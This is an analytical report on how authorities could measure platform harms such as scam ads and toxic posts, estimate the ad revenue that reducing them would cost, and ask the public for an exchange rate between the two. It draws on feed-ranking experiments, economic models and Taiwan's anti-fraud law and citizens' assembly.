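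In the first experiment, in March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds on a mock website, or to no feed. They asked people to read 60 political posts, which took about seven minutes on average. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. The table compares each group with people whose feed ranked posts by likes, comments and shares.

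| What people saw | Change in animosity (points) | Effect in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | −0.40 | under 0.001 |
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −4.97 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| Posts in time order | −4.82 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.48 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.21 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
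| A balance of left and right | −0.95 | −0.06 | 0.65 |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom of the feed reduced animosity by about 5 points. Showing posts in chronological order reduced it just as much, without any scoring. People who saw no feed had the least animosity, although the difference between them and people who saw the downranked feed could be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that ranking by engagement causes harm than that the democratic score helps.

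The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. Jia and colleagues say they used a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons, but the p-values they report match the uncorrected ones. Their hypothesis about animosity involved six comparisons, so the correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. Neither the result for the downranked feed nor the result for the replaced feed meets that threshold.

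A later experiment with 558 people replicated the main result, which makes it more believable. GPT-4 scored the posts, and the downranked feed again reduced animosity by a quarter of a standard deviation.

In the first experiment, no feed changed people's support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. The drop in animosity came mainly from people with weak party loyalties. People who saw the warnings felt more strongly that the platform threatened free expression. Moving or replacing posts did not have this effect, perhaps because nobody could see it happening. Platforms may like that these changes go unnoticed, but it should worry anyone who thinks people have a right to know how a feed treats political speech.

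To automate the scoring, Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4 a post along with the definition of one attitude at a time and the factors to look for, and it returned a rating and a reason. They refined the instructions on 205 posts and tested them on the other 200. The model's total scores correlated well with the human ones (rank correlation 0.75), but agreement on individual attitudes varied widely. It was 0.81 for partisan animosity and −0.09, no better than chance, for support for undemocratic practices.

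The instructions may explain the failure. A post scored 3 on undemocratic practices if it supported such a practice and contained both name-calling and emotional language. It scored 2 if it contained name-calling or emotional language but supported no such practice. A calm post in favour of ignoring an election result therefore fitted none of the scores. An authority that checked only the total would have missed this.

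The method leaves out several things a public decision would need. Participants read the feed only once, so the experiments could not show whether the effect lasts or how post authors would respond to losing reach. Time spent did not fall significantly, but a test with about 200 people per feed could not detect a drop of 1 or 2%, which would matter a great deal to a company like Meta.

Researchers also chose which attitudes to discourage, though Jia and colleagues hope that values will be chosen through participatory processes in future. A platform could adopt their score voluntarily, but a government that imposed it would have to rule on which "politicised facts" are true.

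### Limits based on population health

Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, would judge a platform by its effects on groups of people and leave individual posts to ordinary moderation. They separate acute harms, which one person or system inflicts on another in a short time, from structural harms, which build up in a population through repeated exposure. For structural harms, they want product teams to track measures of population health alongside their growth targets and to meet a "do no harm" standard on those health measures. Under this harm cap, in which *H* is an outcome, a company could maximise profit, or anything else, up to the point where population health meaningfully suffered.

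Suppose a platform wants to introduce autoplay. It could give the feature to a random half of a test group, then ask both halves about their sleep and mood. If the half with autoplay did worse by more than an agreed margin, the platform would have to change or drop the feature, however much revenue it brought in. Lubin and Gilbert would begin with mental health and social trust, because they think people already broadly agree that these matter.

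The difficulty is establishing causation, because teenagers become depressed for many reasons. A national rise in depression does not show which app contributed, or whether any did. Lubin and Gilbert reply that society first needs to be able to observe causal connections, and that full explanations can come later. They point to 19th-century public health, where measurement and policy improved together. A randomised trial fits this approach because it can show that a feature does harm before anyone knows why.

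Instagram already had some of the tools for measuring harm in 2021. It surveyed both ordinary users and a "holdout" group, which a company keeps on an older version of its product to measure the effects of its changes. The researchers wanted enough respondents to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about data privacy.

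Such trials miss harm that spreads from user to user. If a feature makes some teenagers crueller, their classmates in the comparison group suffer too, and the difference between the groups understates the damage. The problem is worse for social trust, which a whole society shares. An authority could compare towns instead of individuals, but it would have far fewer units to compare, and people in different towns still talk to each other online.

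Harm may also be small on average or slow to appear. To reliably detect a change of a hundredth of a standard deviation, a trial needs about 160,000 people in each group. A large platform can run such a trial for a month but will resist keeping a popular feature from so many people for years. Lubin and Gilbert's proposal therefore looks most practical for features with quick effects, such as lost sleep. For fraud, the authority may not need a trial, because banks can ask victims where they met the fraudster.

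### Models that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled items rather than from the written rule, so if the rule changes, people have to label items again and engineers have to retrain the classifier. A large language model can instead take the rule and a post as input and assess whether the rule applies to the post. Jia and colleagues' instructions for GPT-4 were an early example. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models built to apply whatever policy the user supplies.

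This removes the need to label training data in bulk and retrain the system. It is also attractive for a democratic process, because the system can apply the same text that people debate. Before settling on a definition of fraud, a citizens' panel could see how each of two drafts would treat last week's ads.

Someone still has to choose the concept, write the definition and pick the examples, which now go into the instructions. If the definition is vague, the model fills the gaps with what it learned in training, which may not be what the public meant. Blackwell's complaint about vague and Western-centred rules would apply just as much if a model followed those rules exactly.

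Human labels are still necessary, though fewer of them. Jia and colleagues needed their 200 human-labelled test posts to discover that GPT-4 failed on undemocratic practices. OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better than its policy-reading models.

The threshold formulas in the previous section need calibrated scores, and a language model's verdict is not automatically a probability. An inspector therefore has to check the model's scores against labelled items before using them. The authority should also keep to one version of the model for measurement, because a supplier's software update could otherwise change the measured harm.

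A language model can judge whether an ad is a scam, but ordinary software should then apply the exchange rate between revenue and harm. Putting the rate in the written policy would leave the balancing to the model, which may not interpret numbers consistently. To make interpretation more consistent, *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) pairs a threshold below 0.15 with the words "extremely sensitive" and one between 0.55 and 0.75 with "tolerant". If the public decided to give up $10 per thousand fraudulent views, the application of that rate should not depend on how a model understands adjectives.

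### A separate measure for every user

People disagree about what is hateful, so Gajewska and colleagues propose using language models to personalise moderation. Each user has a profile with a threshold for each of ten qualities of a post, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. A new user starts with the population's median thresholds. When a user flags a post as hateful, the system lowers their thresholds towards that post's scores. For example, if a new user with a threshold of 0.5 for insult flags a post that scores 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.41. The system adjusts the thresholds more slowly as the user rates more posts.

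One model selects "experts", which are models instructed to judge a post as a sociologist, linguist or psychologist would. Another can imitate the user when the experts disagree, and a final model makes the decision. Gajewska and colleagues report accuracy up to 32% higher than that of systems without personal profiles.

Personal profiles work well for lawful speech. An authority in a country with free-speech rights should not decide how much crude political abuse adults may read, and with profiles it would not have to. Some public decisions would remain. Gajewska and colleagues keep a platform-wide safety standard that no user can switch off, and someone has to set it. Someone also has to set the starting thresholds, because many people will probably never train their profile and will keep the thresholds they started with.

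If a user does not flag a post that scores more than 0.1 above a threshold, the system also treats this as a sign of tolerance, raises that threshold and lets more through. But people often respond to a bad experience in other ways. In Instagram's survey, the most common reaction was to block or mute the account, followed by closing the app. The system would count a user who closed the app in disgust as tolerant unless she flagged the post first.

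Personal settings also cannot deal with externalities. Someone who enjoys posts that dehumanise immigrants can choose to see them, but immigrants are harmed if the posts lead him to treat them worse. The approach fails altogether for fraud, because a victim does not flag a scam he believes. The system would treat his silence as tolerance and show him more scams. The public decision about fraud therefore still applies.

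### How a proxy fails

Every harm measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. A proxy can work well as long as nobody is trying to change it. Once a company has a reason to change it, the company will look for the easiest way to do so, which may not reduce the harm itself.

The clearest documented case is Facebook's score for "meaningful social interactions", which Hagey and Horwitz described. Comments and reshares were a fair sign that a post mattered to people while few posters were trying to get them. Once Facebook used the score to decide what people saw, some posters, including the Polish party whose posts turned mostly negative, found that anger was an easy way to get comments. The score then rewarded a kind of interaction that Facebook had not meant to encourage.

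A harm measure can fail in the same way. Suppose a cap allows 20 fraudulent views per 10,000 ad views, and a platform has 30. The platform could meet the cap by blocking a third of the scams, or by leaving them all in place and showing 50% more ads, all of them legitimate. The second option would earn it more money, while just as many people saw scams. An authority can prevent this by counting fraudulent views per user instead of per ad view.

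The platform could also try to change what counts as harm. Tennessee points out that Meta writes the rules behind its own prevalence figures, which gives it a reason to write them narrowly. According to Media Matters, a watchdog group, Meta's rules did not clearly stop adults from filling the comments under a teenager's posts with kiss emojis, and gaps like this made its child-safety statistics look better. Such gaps weaken the measure, but they do not prove that Meta narrowed any rule to improve its figures.

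Jia and colleagues' score would probably become a less accurate measure too if a large platform adopted it. Politicians who lost reach because of name-calling could drop the insults and keep the message, and the instructions given to GPT-4 included no score for calm support of an undemocratic practice.

Several warning signs can tell an authority that a proxy is failing:

- Sampled fraud falls by half, but banks report the same losses from the platform.
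- Ads pile up just outside the definition, such as "trading courses" that lead to the same fake investment.
- The measure drops in the week that the platform changes a rule, an ad format or its sampling method.
- Authors or advertisers start to redesign their material around the score.
- The company restricts access to a measure that disagrees with the one it publishes. In 2021 Meta limited the results of its Instagram survey to a group of 66 people, according to Tennessee.

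The best protection is to give the platform no control over the definition or the sampling, and to keep a second measure that doesn't affect what the platform pays. When the authority changes a definition, it should relabel an old sample under the new one, so people can tell a real fall in harm from a change in wording. For scam ads, it could base a harm price on sampled views, weighted by the average loss for each kind of scam, and compare the result every year with the losses that banks trace to the platform.

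## Estimating what a reduction in harm costs in revenue

Once an authority has a harm measure, it needs to know how much revenue the platform would lose at each level of harm. The platform can find this out by experiment, but the answer will depend on how long the experiment runs, how advertisers respond and whether rival platforms have to follow the same rule.

### Drawing the curve

The platform randomly assigns its users to groups, runs the moderation system at a different threshold for each group, and records revenue and measured harm per user. Each group gives one point on a graph of revenue against harm, and the trade-off curve consists of the points for which no other group had both higher revenue and less harm. Random assignment lets the platform separate the threshold's effect on revenue from the effects of Christmas advertising or a new ad format, which it could not do if it tightened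 the threshold for everyone at once.

A trial needs more than two groups to show how the cost of preventing each view changes as the threshold gets stricter. On the invented platform with a billion ad views a day, a trial of thresholds 0.95 and 0.1 would show that the stricter one, 0.1, costs $33,000 a day and prevents three million fraudulent views, or $11 per thousand. An authority willing to give up $10 per thousand would reject it. Adding groups at 0.7 and 0.4 would show that preventing the first two million views costs only $6.50 per thousand, and that preventing the last million costs $20 per thousand.

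The groups also have to be large, because some users bring in much more revenue than others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 16(σ/δ)²

users, where σ is the standard deviation of revenue per user. Suppose the invented platform earns $5 million a day, so moving from 0.95 to 0.4 costs it 0.26% of revenue, and suppose σ is twice the average revenue per user. Each group then needs about nine million people. The platform can reduce that number by comparing users with their own records from before the trial, but only a large platform could detect losses this small.

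Advertisers can distort the result because they buy from all the groups at once. Suppose a scammer has $1,000 to spend and the stricter setting keeps him away from half the users. He spends the whole $1,000 on the other half. Scaling up the trial result would then put the cost of blocking him everywhere at $2,000, although he never had more than $1,000. The trial can also understate the cost, because honest advertisers easily fill the freed ad space in a small trial but may not have the budget to fill it across the whole platform. Dividing each advertiser's budget between the groups in advance would prevent much of this distortion.

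For ads, the platform can make a first estimate more easily from its auction records. It can rerun last month's auctions without the ads that a lower threshold would have blocked, and add up what the runners-up would have paid. Subtracting that total from the revenue the blocked ads brought in gives the immediate loss. This estimate leaves out the effects of advertisers changing their bids or users changing their habits.

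A trial can test looser settings as well as stricter ones, to measure how much revenue the current rules already cost. That seems reasonable for a feature such as autoplay. For scam ads, looser settings would mean showing people frauds that the platform can already block, so the trial should compare the current threshold only with stricter ones.

### Who holds the data

Only the company can run a trial of this kind, unless the law gives an authority the power to order one. Outside researchers have usually needed the company's cooperation. For a large study of the 2020 American election, researchers worked with Meta to get what Fortune (2023) called unprecedented access to Facebook and Instagram data, and they said that Meta had no control over their findings. They found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no measurable effect on polarisation. The authority should always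 measure harm in the same trial as revenue, because a change can cost a platform money without reducing harm.

A company has reason to overstate the cost of reducing harm if the authority will use the figure to set a cap. In the earlier example, the right cap made the platform prevent ten million fraudulent views a day. If the company could persuade the authority that preventing each million costs $3,000 more than it does, the cap would require only seven million. A harm price set at the public's exchange rate gives the company less reason to exaggerate, because that price does not depend on its costs. But a high estimate might still lead people to choose a lower rate.

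The company can exaggerate the lost revenue without lying. It can report the revenue from the blocked ads but leave out the revenue from their replacements, count the income from fraud itself as a loss, or end the trial before honest advertisers have filled the space. But Facebook said publicly in October 2021 that the idea of profiting at the expense of people's safety "misunderstands where our own commercial interests lie", and that it had invested $13 billion in keeping people safe, according to Fortune (2021). If safety does serve those interests, further reductions in harm should cost the company little revenue.

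The authority can guard against exaggeration by specifying the trial's settings, outcome measures and length before it begins. It should also ask for estimates the company made for its own managers, such as Meta's forecast of the revenue it would lose by verifying every advertiser. These are more believable than figures prepared for a regulator, although a manager who dislikes a safety measure may exaggerate too.

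### Hiding toxic posts on three platforms

Researchers can run a small version of the experiment without the company's help if volunteers install a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, describes how the extension captures the feed as it loads, changes it, and then adds any new buttons or labels.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They wanted to test whether rude or hostile posts hold people's attention even if people dislike them. Social psychology suggests they might, because negative events affect behaviour more than positive ones (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

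They recruited 742 people in the United States in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what people did. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen 391 of them, without telling them. A classifier estimated the share of human raters who would call each item toxic, and the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms would have shown and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

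| Change per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Ads shown | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%, significant only at the 10% level) | no data |
| Ad clicks | −0.04 (−19%) | −0.06 (−20%) | no data |

The ad figures include the few ads that the extension hid, so the fall in ads shown comes from people scrolling less. Using 2022 ad prices of $6.72 per thousand on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at $440 across all users.

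Their numbers also give a rough estimate of the revenue lost per item hidden. Facebook offered each person about 71 posts and comments a day. The extension hid 3.5 of them, and Facebook lost about 1.5 cents in ad revenue, or roughly $4.40 per thousand items hidden. On Twitter, the extension hid about 13.5 items a day and the loss was a tenth of a cent, or 7 cents per thousand. The cost was about 60 times as high on Facebook because its ads sold for more, its users cut back more and it had fewer toxic items to hide. An authority should not assume that one platform's trade-off curve resembles another's.

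These estimates are single points rather than curves, because everyone in the treated group had the same threshold. They are also imprecise. The true fall in ads could plausibly be from 17% to 36% on Facebook, and it could be zero on Twitter. With standard errors that account more fully for the correlation between one person's behaviour on different days, the fall in engagement across all platforms was significant only at the 10% level. The result for Facebook alone was more robust.

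The volunteers were heavy desktop users, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. On Twitter, at least, they did not shift their activity to their phones, since they also posted less from the mobile app. Another possible problem is the delay before the extension hid an item, typically 0.4 seconds. AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026) describes a follow-up that tests whether such delays affect people on Facebook. The researchers expect no effect but plan to adjust their earlier results if they find one.

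Lost engagement does not show that users lost anything they valued. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Some evidence suggested that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, so they may have been clicking on something that made them worse off. Swearing did not have that effect, and some people found it entertaining.

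Most of what the extension hid was lawful speech, which an American authority could not order a platform to hide. The results also do not show what it costs to block scam ads, because a platform that blocks one loses the advertiser's payment, in addition to any effect the blocking has on users' attention.

### Engagement is not revenue

Facebook ran a much larger test in February 2018, when a researcher almost entirely turned off news feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results from a leaked document, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes that account at length. Engagement fell significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, which Facebook normally demotes because users complain about their quality.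 Facebook still earned more, because people scrolled for longer in search of something interesting and saw more ads.

Ad revenue is the product of four quantities:

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × revenue per ad

Likes and comments affect revenue only if they change one of the four factors, for instance by bringing friends back. If people spend 10% less time on a platform but see 12% more ads per minute, revenue rises slightly. In the extension experiment, people spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads, probably because they scrolled through about 25% fewer posts in the feed. So when Facebook's team found that demoting posts "bad for the world" reduced sessions, it had not yet measured a loss of revenue.

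Besides sessions, Facebook used growth in weekly active users as a proxy, according to Senate testimony in 2021 by Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist. When senators asked which metrics it used to set its teams' goals, Facebook (2021) replied that, broadly, it aimed at "building the best app over the long term". An authority that accepts a fall in sessions as evidence of lost revenue could be badly wrong, and in the 2018 test it would have got the sign of the effect wrong.

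A company that cared only about revenue could still reasonably have kept ranking on if it was thinking a few years ahead, because the extra money from turning it off might have lasted only until annoyed users gave up. The test is therefore weak evidence against the claim that Facebook puts profit first, although Techdirt argues that such a company would have turned ranking off. Gizmodo published another leaked document, in which an employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever Facebook disables ranking. That is hard to reconcile with people spending longer in the feed during the test, unless the two documents measured usage differently. Meta warns investors that less engagement could significantly harm its revenue, as Gizmodo Australia notes.

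### How strict would each kind of platform be?

Economic models cannot supply the numbers for a particular platform, but they help show which effects a trial might miss. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) compares an ad-funded platform, a subscription platform and a social planner (an imaginary authority that maximises total welfare).

In the model, each user has an extremeness *x* between 0 and 1 and gets α*x* from posting, so extreme users enjoy it most. Everybody gets a benefit *v* from reading, minus the extremeness of every post more extreme than their own. The moderation system removes all posts above a cut-off *y*, and the people who wrote them leave. A lower cut-off is stricter. The last column uses *v* = 0.25 and α = 0.2.

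| Who decides | What it maximises | Cut-off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription platform | Fee × number of users | √(2*v*/3) | 0.41 |
| Social planner | Sum of users' welfare | (α + √(α² + 4*v*))/2 | 0.61 |
| Ad-funded platform | Number of users | √(2*v*) | 0.71 |

The ad-funded platform earns the same from each user, so it admits as many as possible. It accepts more and more extreme people until the mildest user is about to leave. The planner stops earlier, at the point where one more user would harm the others by more than she gains. In the example, a user at 0.61 gains 0.37 and harms the others by 0.37. Users between 0.61 and 0.71 do more harm than good, but the ad-funded platform still earns ad revenue from each of them. The subscription platform is strictest because it can charge for a pleasant feed. It excludes some people whose presence would be good on balance, since the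 remaining users will pay more without them.

This ordering holds only when all three moderate. If people care enough about posting, nobody in the model moderates. As α rises, the planner stops moderating first, then the subscription platform, and finally the ad-funded one. Commercial platforms therefore moderate in some cases where the planner would leave everything up. In an essay on the model, Yildirim, Zhang and Liu conclude that regulation should vary with how a platform earns its money. Their evidence from real platforms is tentative. Among 103 social media services, those funded by ads tended to have less restrictive written policies, and the only two that did not moderate were funded by subscriptions.

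However, the planner's sum includes only people who use the platform. It leaves out anyone harmed without having an account, such as a person whom a mob attacks after reading a false rumour. If each post also does 0.1 of harm to outsiders and the other numbers stay the same, the planner's cut-off falls from 0.61 to 0.5. If the harm to outsiders is more than about 0.17 per post, the planner becomes stricter than the subscription platform. An authority concerned with externalities should therefore not use the published ordering to decide how strict to be.

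Liu and colleagues also find that an ad-funded platform may prefer an inaccurate classifier to a perfect one, even if the perfect one is free. When users do not mind removals much, a classifier that misses some extreme posts lets the platform keep more of its extreme users without losing as many mild ones. The subscription platform and the planner always want the better classifier. If this happens in practice, a trial with the company's existing software will overstate the cost of reducing harm, because part of that cost comes from software the company had no reason to improve. The authority could ask that the trial include the best classifier available.

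### When advertisers want moderation

In that model, each user is worth a fixed amount to advertisers, whatever else is on the platform. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) models advertisers who object to unsafe content that is not clearly illegal. Moderation then makes their brands safer, but they reach fewer people if users who liked the unsafe content leave.

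Let λ be an advertiser's loss from each unit of unsafe content, *r* what the advertiser earns per user, and ϕ how much users enjoy that content (negative if they dislike it). In the simplest version of the model, more moderation makes the platform more attractive to advertisers when λ is greater than ϕ*r*. If moderation is also cheap enough, the platform makes more money by moderating more. Along part of the trade-off curve, revenue then rises as harm falls, and a profit-seeking platform will move along that part without being ordered to.

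An authority becomes relevant when it wants more moderation than the platform would choose. In the model, a binding order makes the platform safer for brands, so the platform raises its ad price. More advertisers join anyway, and users see more ads, which they find a nuisance. The number of users rises only if they dislike the unsafe content enough, specifically if

−ϕ > λγ / (2 + γ*r*),

where γ is the nuisance of each ad. If γ and *r* are both 1, users have to dislike the content at least a third as much as advertisers do. Otherwise an order meant to protect them drives some of them away. An authority can watch for this by recording the number of ads per user in the trial, and could limit it if necessary.

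Madio and Quinn find that a tax on ad revenue makes things worse. If the platform keeps less from each ad, it has less reason to attract advertisers by moderating content. A harm price does not have this drawback.

An experiment that varies what individual users see will miss most of these effects. A brand decides whether to advertise on Facebook as a whole, and will not pay more because a small group of users sees less harmful content. The experiment therefore measures the lost attention but not the gain in brand safety, so it may overstate the cost, though perhaps not by much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research in which advertisers did not know that their ads appeared near misinformation. They also note that Twitter's average ad price fell from about $1.75 per thousand impressions in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

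The model does not cover scam ads, where the unsafe content is itself a paid ad. Honest advertisers might gain from a stricter threshold because they would face fewer rival bids and because people who have not been cheated may be more willing to click.

### Long-run costs and costs for the whole industry

A short trial can show a loss that later disappears. Suppose a stricter setting immediately reduces revenue by 1%, but also lowers the share of users who leave each month from 1% to 0.9%. Ignoring new users, monthly revenue catches up after about ten months, and the platform recovers the lost revenue within two years. A six-week trial would show only the loss. The reverse can also happen, as it might have if Facebook had left ranking off. The authority should ask for some groups to stay at their settings for a year or more, and for monthly results, to see whether the gap in revenue is widening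 or closing.

The cost to a platform also depends on whether every other platform has to follow the same rule. In the extension experiment, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. The three treated platforms together lost about 2.3 minutes, so most of the lost time may have gone to competitors. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues listed this shift among their main findings when they revised the paper in May 2026. If the other sites had hidden the same content, people would have had less reason to switch, and each platform would probably have lost less.

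In the two-platform version of Madio and Quinn's model, fiercer competition for users also tends to make moderation laxer. A company may therefore be right when it tells an authority that it cannot afford to act alone, but still be able to afford a rule that binds its rivals too.

However, a general rule does not reduce every cost. A platform that is safer than its rivals may attract advertisers from them, but it loses that advantage when they all become equally safe. Scammers blocked by only one platform can spend their money on another, so the industry loses little revenue and the public gains little protection. If all the large platforms block them, the industry loses much more of that revenue, and fewer people lose their savings.

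Measuring the benefit poses a similar problem. When people saw less toxicity, the average toxicity of their own posts fell by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. A small trial misses most of this spillover, so the cost per unit of harm avoided would be lower across a whole platform than the trial's estimate.

To estimate the cost of a general rule, an authority could apply it to all large platforms in some regions before others, and compare ad revenue. Researchers have used Germany's NetzDG in this way to study hateful posts. One study that Madio and Quinn cite found that the law reduced hate speech in tweets on subjects such as migration and religion. Regions are few and differ in many ways, so the estimate would be rough, and the authority should give the public a range rather than a single figure. A range may be enough for people to choose a setting. In the table of settings A to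 E, for example, someone with an exchange rate of 0.3 would still choose C if the true costs were anywhere between half and twice the estimates.

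## Asking the public for the exchange rate

Once an authority can measure harm and estimate what each reduction costs in advertising revenue, it can ask people which reductions are worth it. Nobody seems to have done this yet. Taiwan's government, a team of psychologists and Meta have each asked hundreds or thousands of people about harmful content, but not how much revenue a platform should give up to reduce the harm. An authority can use their methods but will have to write its own question.

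### Five routes to a decision

| Route | Who takes part | What it can decide | Time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in the legislature | Elected members | Anything the constitution allows, including fines and a regulator's powers | Months to years | Members vote on a whole bill and nobody states the rate |
| Regulator's consultation and cost-benefit analysis | Officials, plus whoever responds | Details, within powers the legislature gave | A month or more for comments, often a year in all | Companies know more than the officials and send most of the responses |
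| Citizens' panel | Dozens or hundreds of people drawn by lot | Usually only a recommendation | Weeks to prepare, from an afternoon to several weekends to meet | Most people decline the invitation, and politicians ignore or oversell the result |
| Representative survey with choice tasks | A few thousand people | Nothing by itself, but it can supply a number | Two or three months | People answer in seconds about trade-offs they have never considered |
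| Platform's own forum | People the company invites | Whatever the company agrees to | Months | The company picks the question and may ignore the answer |

A legislature can move quickly when the parties agree. Taiwan's cabinet approved a package against online fraud on 9 May 2024 (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). Ruling and opposition lawmakers worked together on the bill in committee, according to Taiwan's National Immigration Agency, and the resulting Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act was in force by 31 July (Global Compliance News, 2024).

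The Act requires large advertising platforms to verify who places and who pays for each ad, and to take down a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a platform that ignores a notice may be jointly liable for victims' losses. Where this rule applies, it sets an exchange rate that nobody voted on, because the platform may have to pay a dollar for every dollar a victim loses.

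The legislature left the details to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which put its draft rules on public view for 30 days, according to the Taipei Times (2024). A month gives a company with a legal department plenty of time to respond, but it doesn't help a pensioner who has lost her savings and has never heard of the consultation. A regulator can partly make up for this with a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of the harm prevented with the cost. But officials choose those values, and the public may never see them.

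### Taiwan's assembly on information integrity

Taiwan also held a citizens' panel. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online for an afternoon to discuss how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The government had texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Organisers then picked people to match the population by gender, age and region. The participants read a briefing, talked in 44 small groups, questioned experts and answered a survey before and after.

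The sample was less representative than that suggests. Only 11.7% of respondents had no more than a high-school education, while 34.7% had a postgraduate degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The panel therefore included few people who seldom go online for work, and they may well judge a scam ad differently.

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists false information, deepfakes and forged media as its subjects, so scam ads were not the announced subject here either. Participants discussed whether platforms or the government should take the lead, and how platforms should detect, label and correct false content. Revenue came up when some groups asked whether fines would be lower than the profits from breaking the rules. The question was shrewd, since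 Meta's staff were making the same comparison, but the organisers did not ask anyone to put a number on it.

A survey of this kind cannot produce an exchange rate, because people rated each proposal separately from 0 to 10 and never had to give up one thing to get another. After the discussion, for example, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, although two parties can hardly both have the primary responsibility.

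Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from about 83% to 56% after discussion, far more than support for any other proposal. The ministry does not explain the drop, but people may have heard for the first time about a drawback, such as that disclosure could help scammers evade detection. If so, an authority could get very different answers about a trade-off depending on whether it briefed people before surveying them.

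Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has described the assembly as much more decisive. In Tang's account, more than 85% of participants were happy with a package of policies, the other 15% could live with it, and "so, it became law". The package included making a social media company liable for a victim's full loss and slowing connections to its videos if it did not comply. Tang said elsewhere that the participants were there, like jurors, "to steer the advertisement-recommendation system together".

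The Act contains joint liability and traffic restrictions, so the assembly may have influenced it. But the ministry's own report says only that the findings correspond to the cabinet's draft bill, and it gives separate ratings for each proposal, not a vote on a package. Taiwan had also passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished, so the government was already moving towards verification before it sent the first text message. The assembly probably made the bill easier to pass, but it did not choose the balance between revenue and harm.

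The size of the fall in scam ads is also uncertain. *United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that the ministry's scanning system found about 388 high-risk financial and investment ads a week in June 2026, down 99% from a peak of 77,484 in 2024. Ads impersonating someone fell by 98%, from 38,139 a week to about 670. Comparing with the worst week on record makes any policy look more effective, and the system counts only scams it recognises. Meta's own tests of advertiser verification found a much smaller fall.

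Police figures are a better guide because they include the money lost. Reported cases of telephone and online fraud were 43% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, and losses were 71% lower, according to the technology site Kocpc (2026). But government data reported by TVBS News show that losses surged between March and May 2025, a few months after verification became compulsory for all advertisers. Fraud in Taiwan has probably fallen a good deal, but Tang's verdict that deepfake investment scams are "all but solved" goes further than the evidence. Nobody has separated the effect of the law from that of the ministry's scanning or the police.

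### A choice experiment and a company's forums

A choice experiment comes closer to producing an exchange rate, because people decide about whole cases instead of rating one idea at a time. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) gave 2,564 Americans 16 invented cases each. In each case, someone had posted misinformation about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The researchers randomly varied who the person was, their party, their number of followers, whether they had done it before, whether the posts were false or only misleading, and the consequences. Respondents decided whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend the account.

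Respondents chose removal in most cases, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. Because the details varied at random, Kozyreva and colleagues could measure how much each one mattered. Changing the consequences from none to severe raised the chance of removal by 9 percentage points, and changing a first offence to a repeated one raised it by 4. Severe consequences therefore counted a little over twice as much as a repeated offence in decisions to remove posts. For account suspension, the effects were 19 and 17 points, so the two counted almost equally.

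Dividing one effect by another gives an exchange rate between the two details. If one of the varied details had been the platform's lost revenue, the same division would have given the rate an authority needs. Kozyreva and colleagues did not include money, and most of the posts in their cases were lawful speech, which an American authority should keep off the agenda. But somebody could run the same design on scam ads within a few months, since their fieldwork took less than seven weeks.

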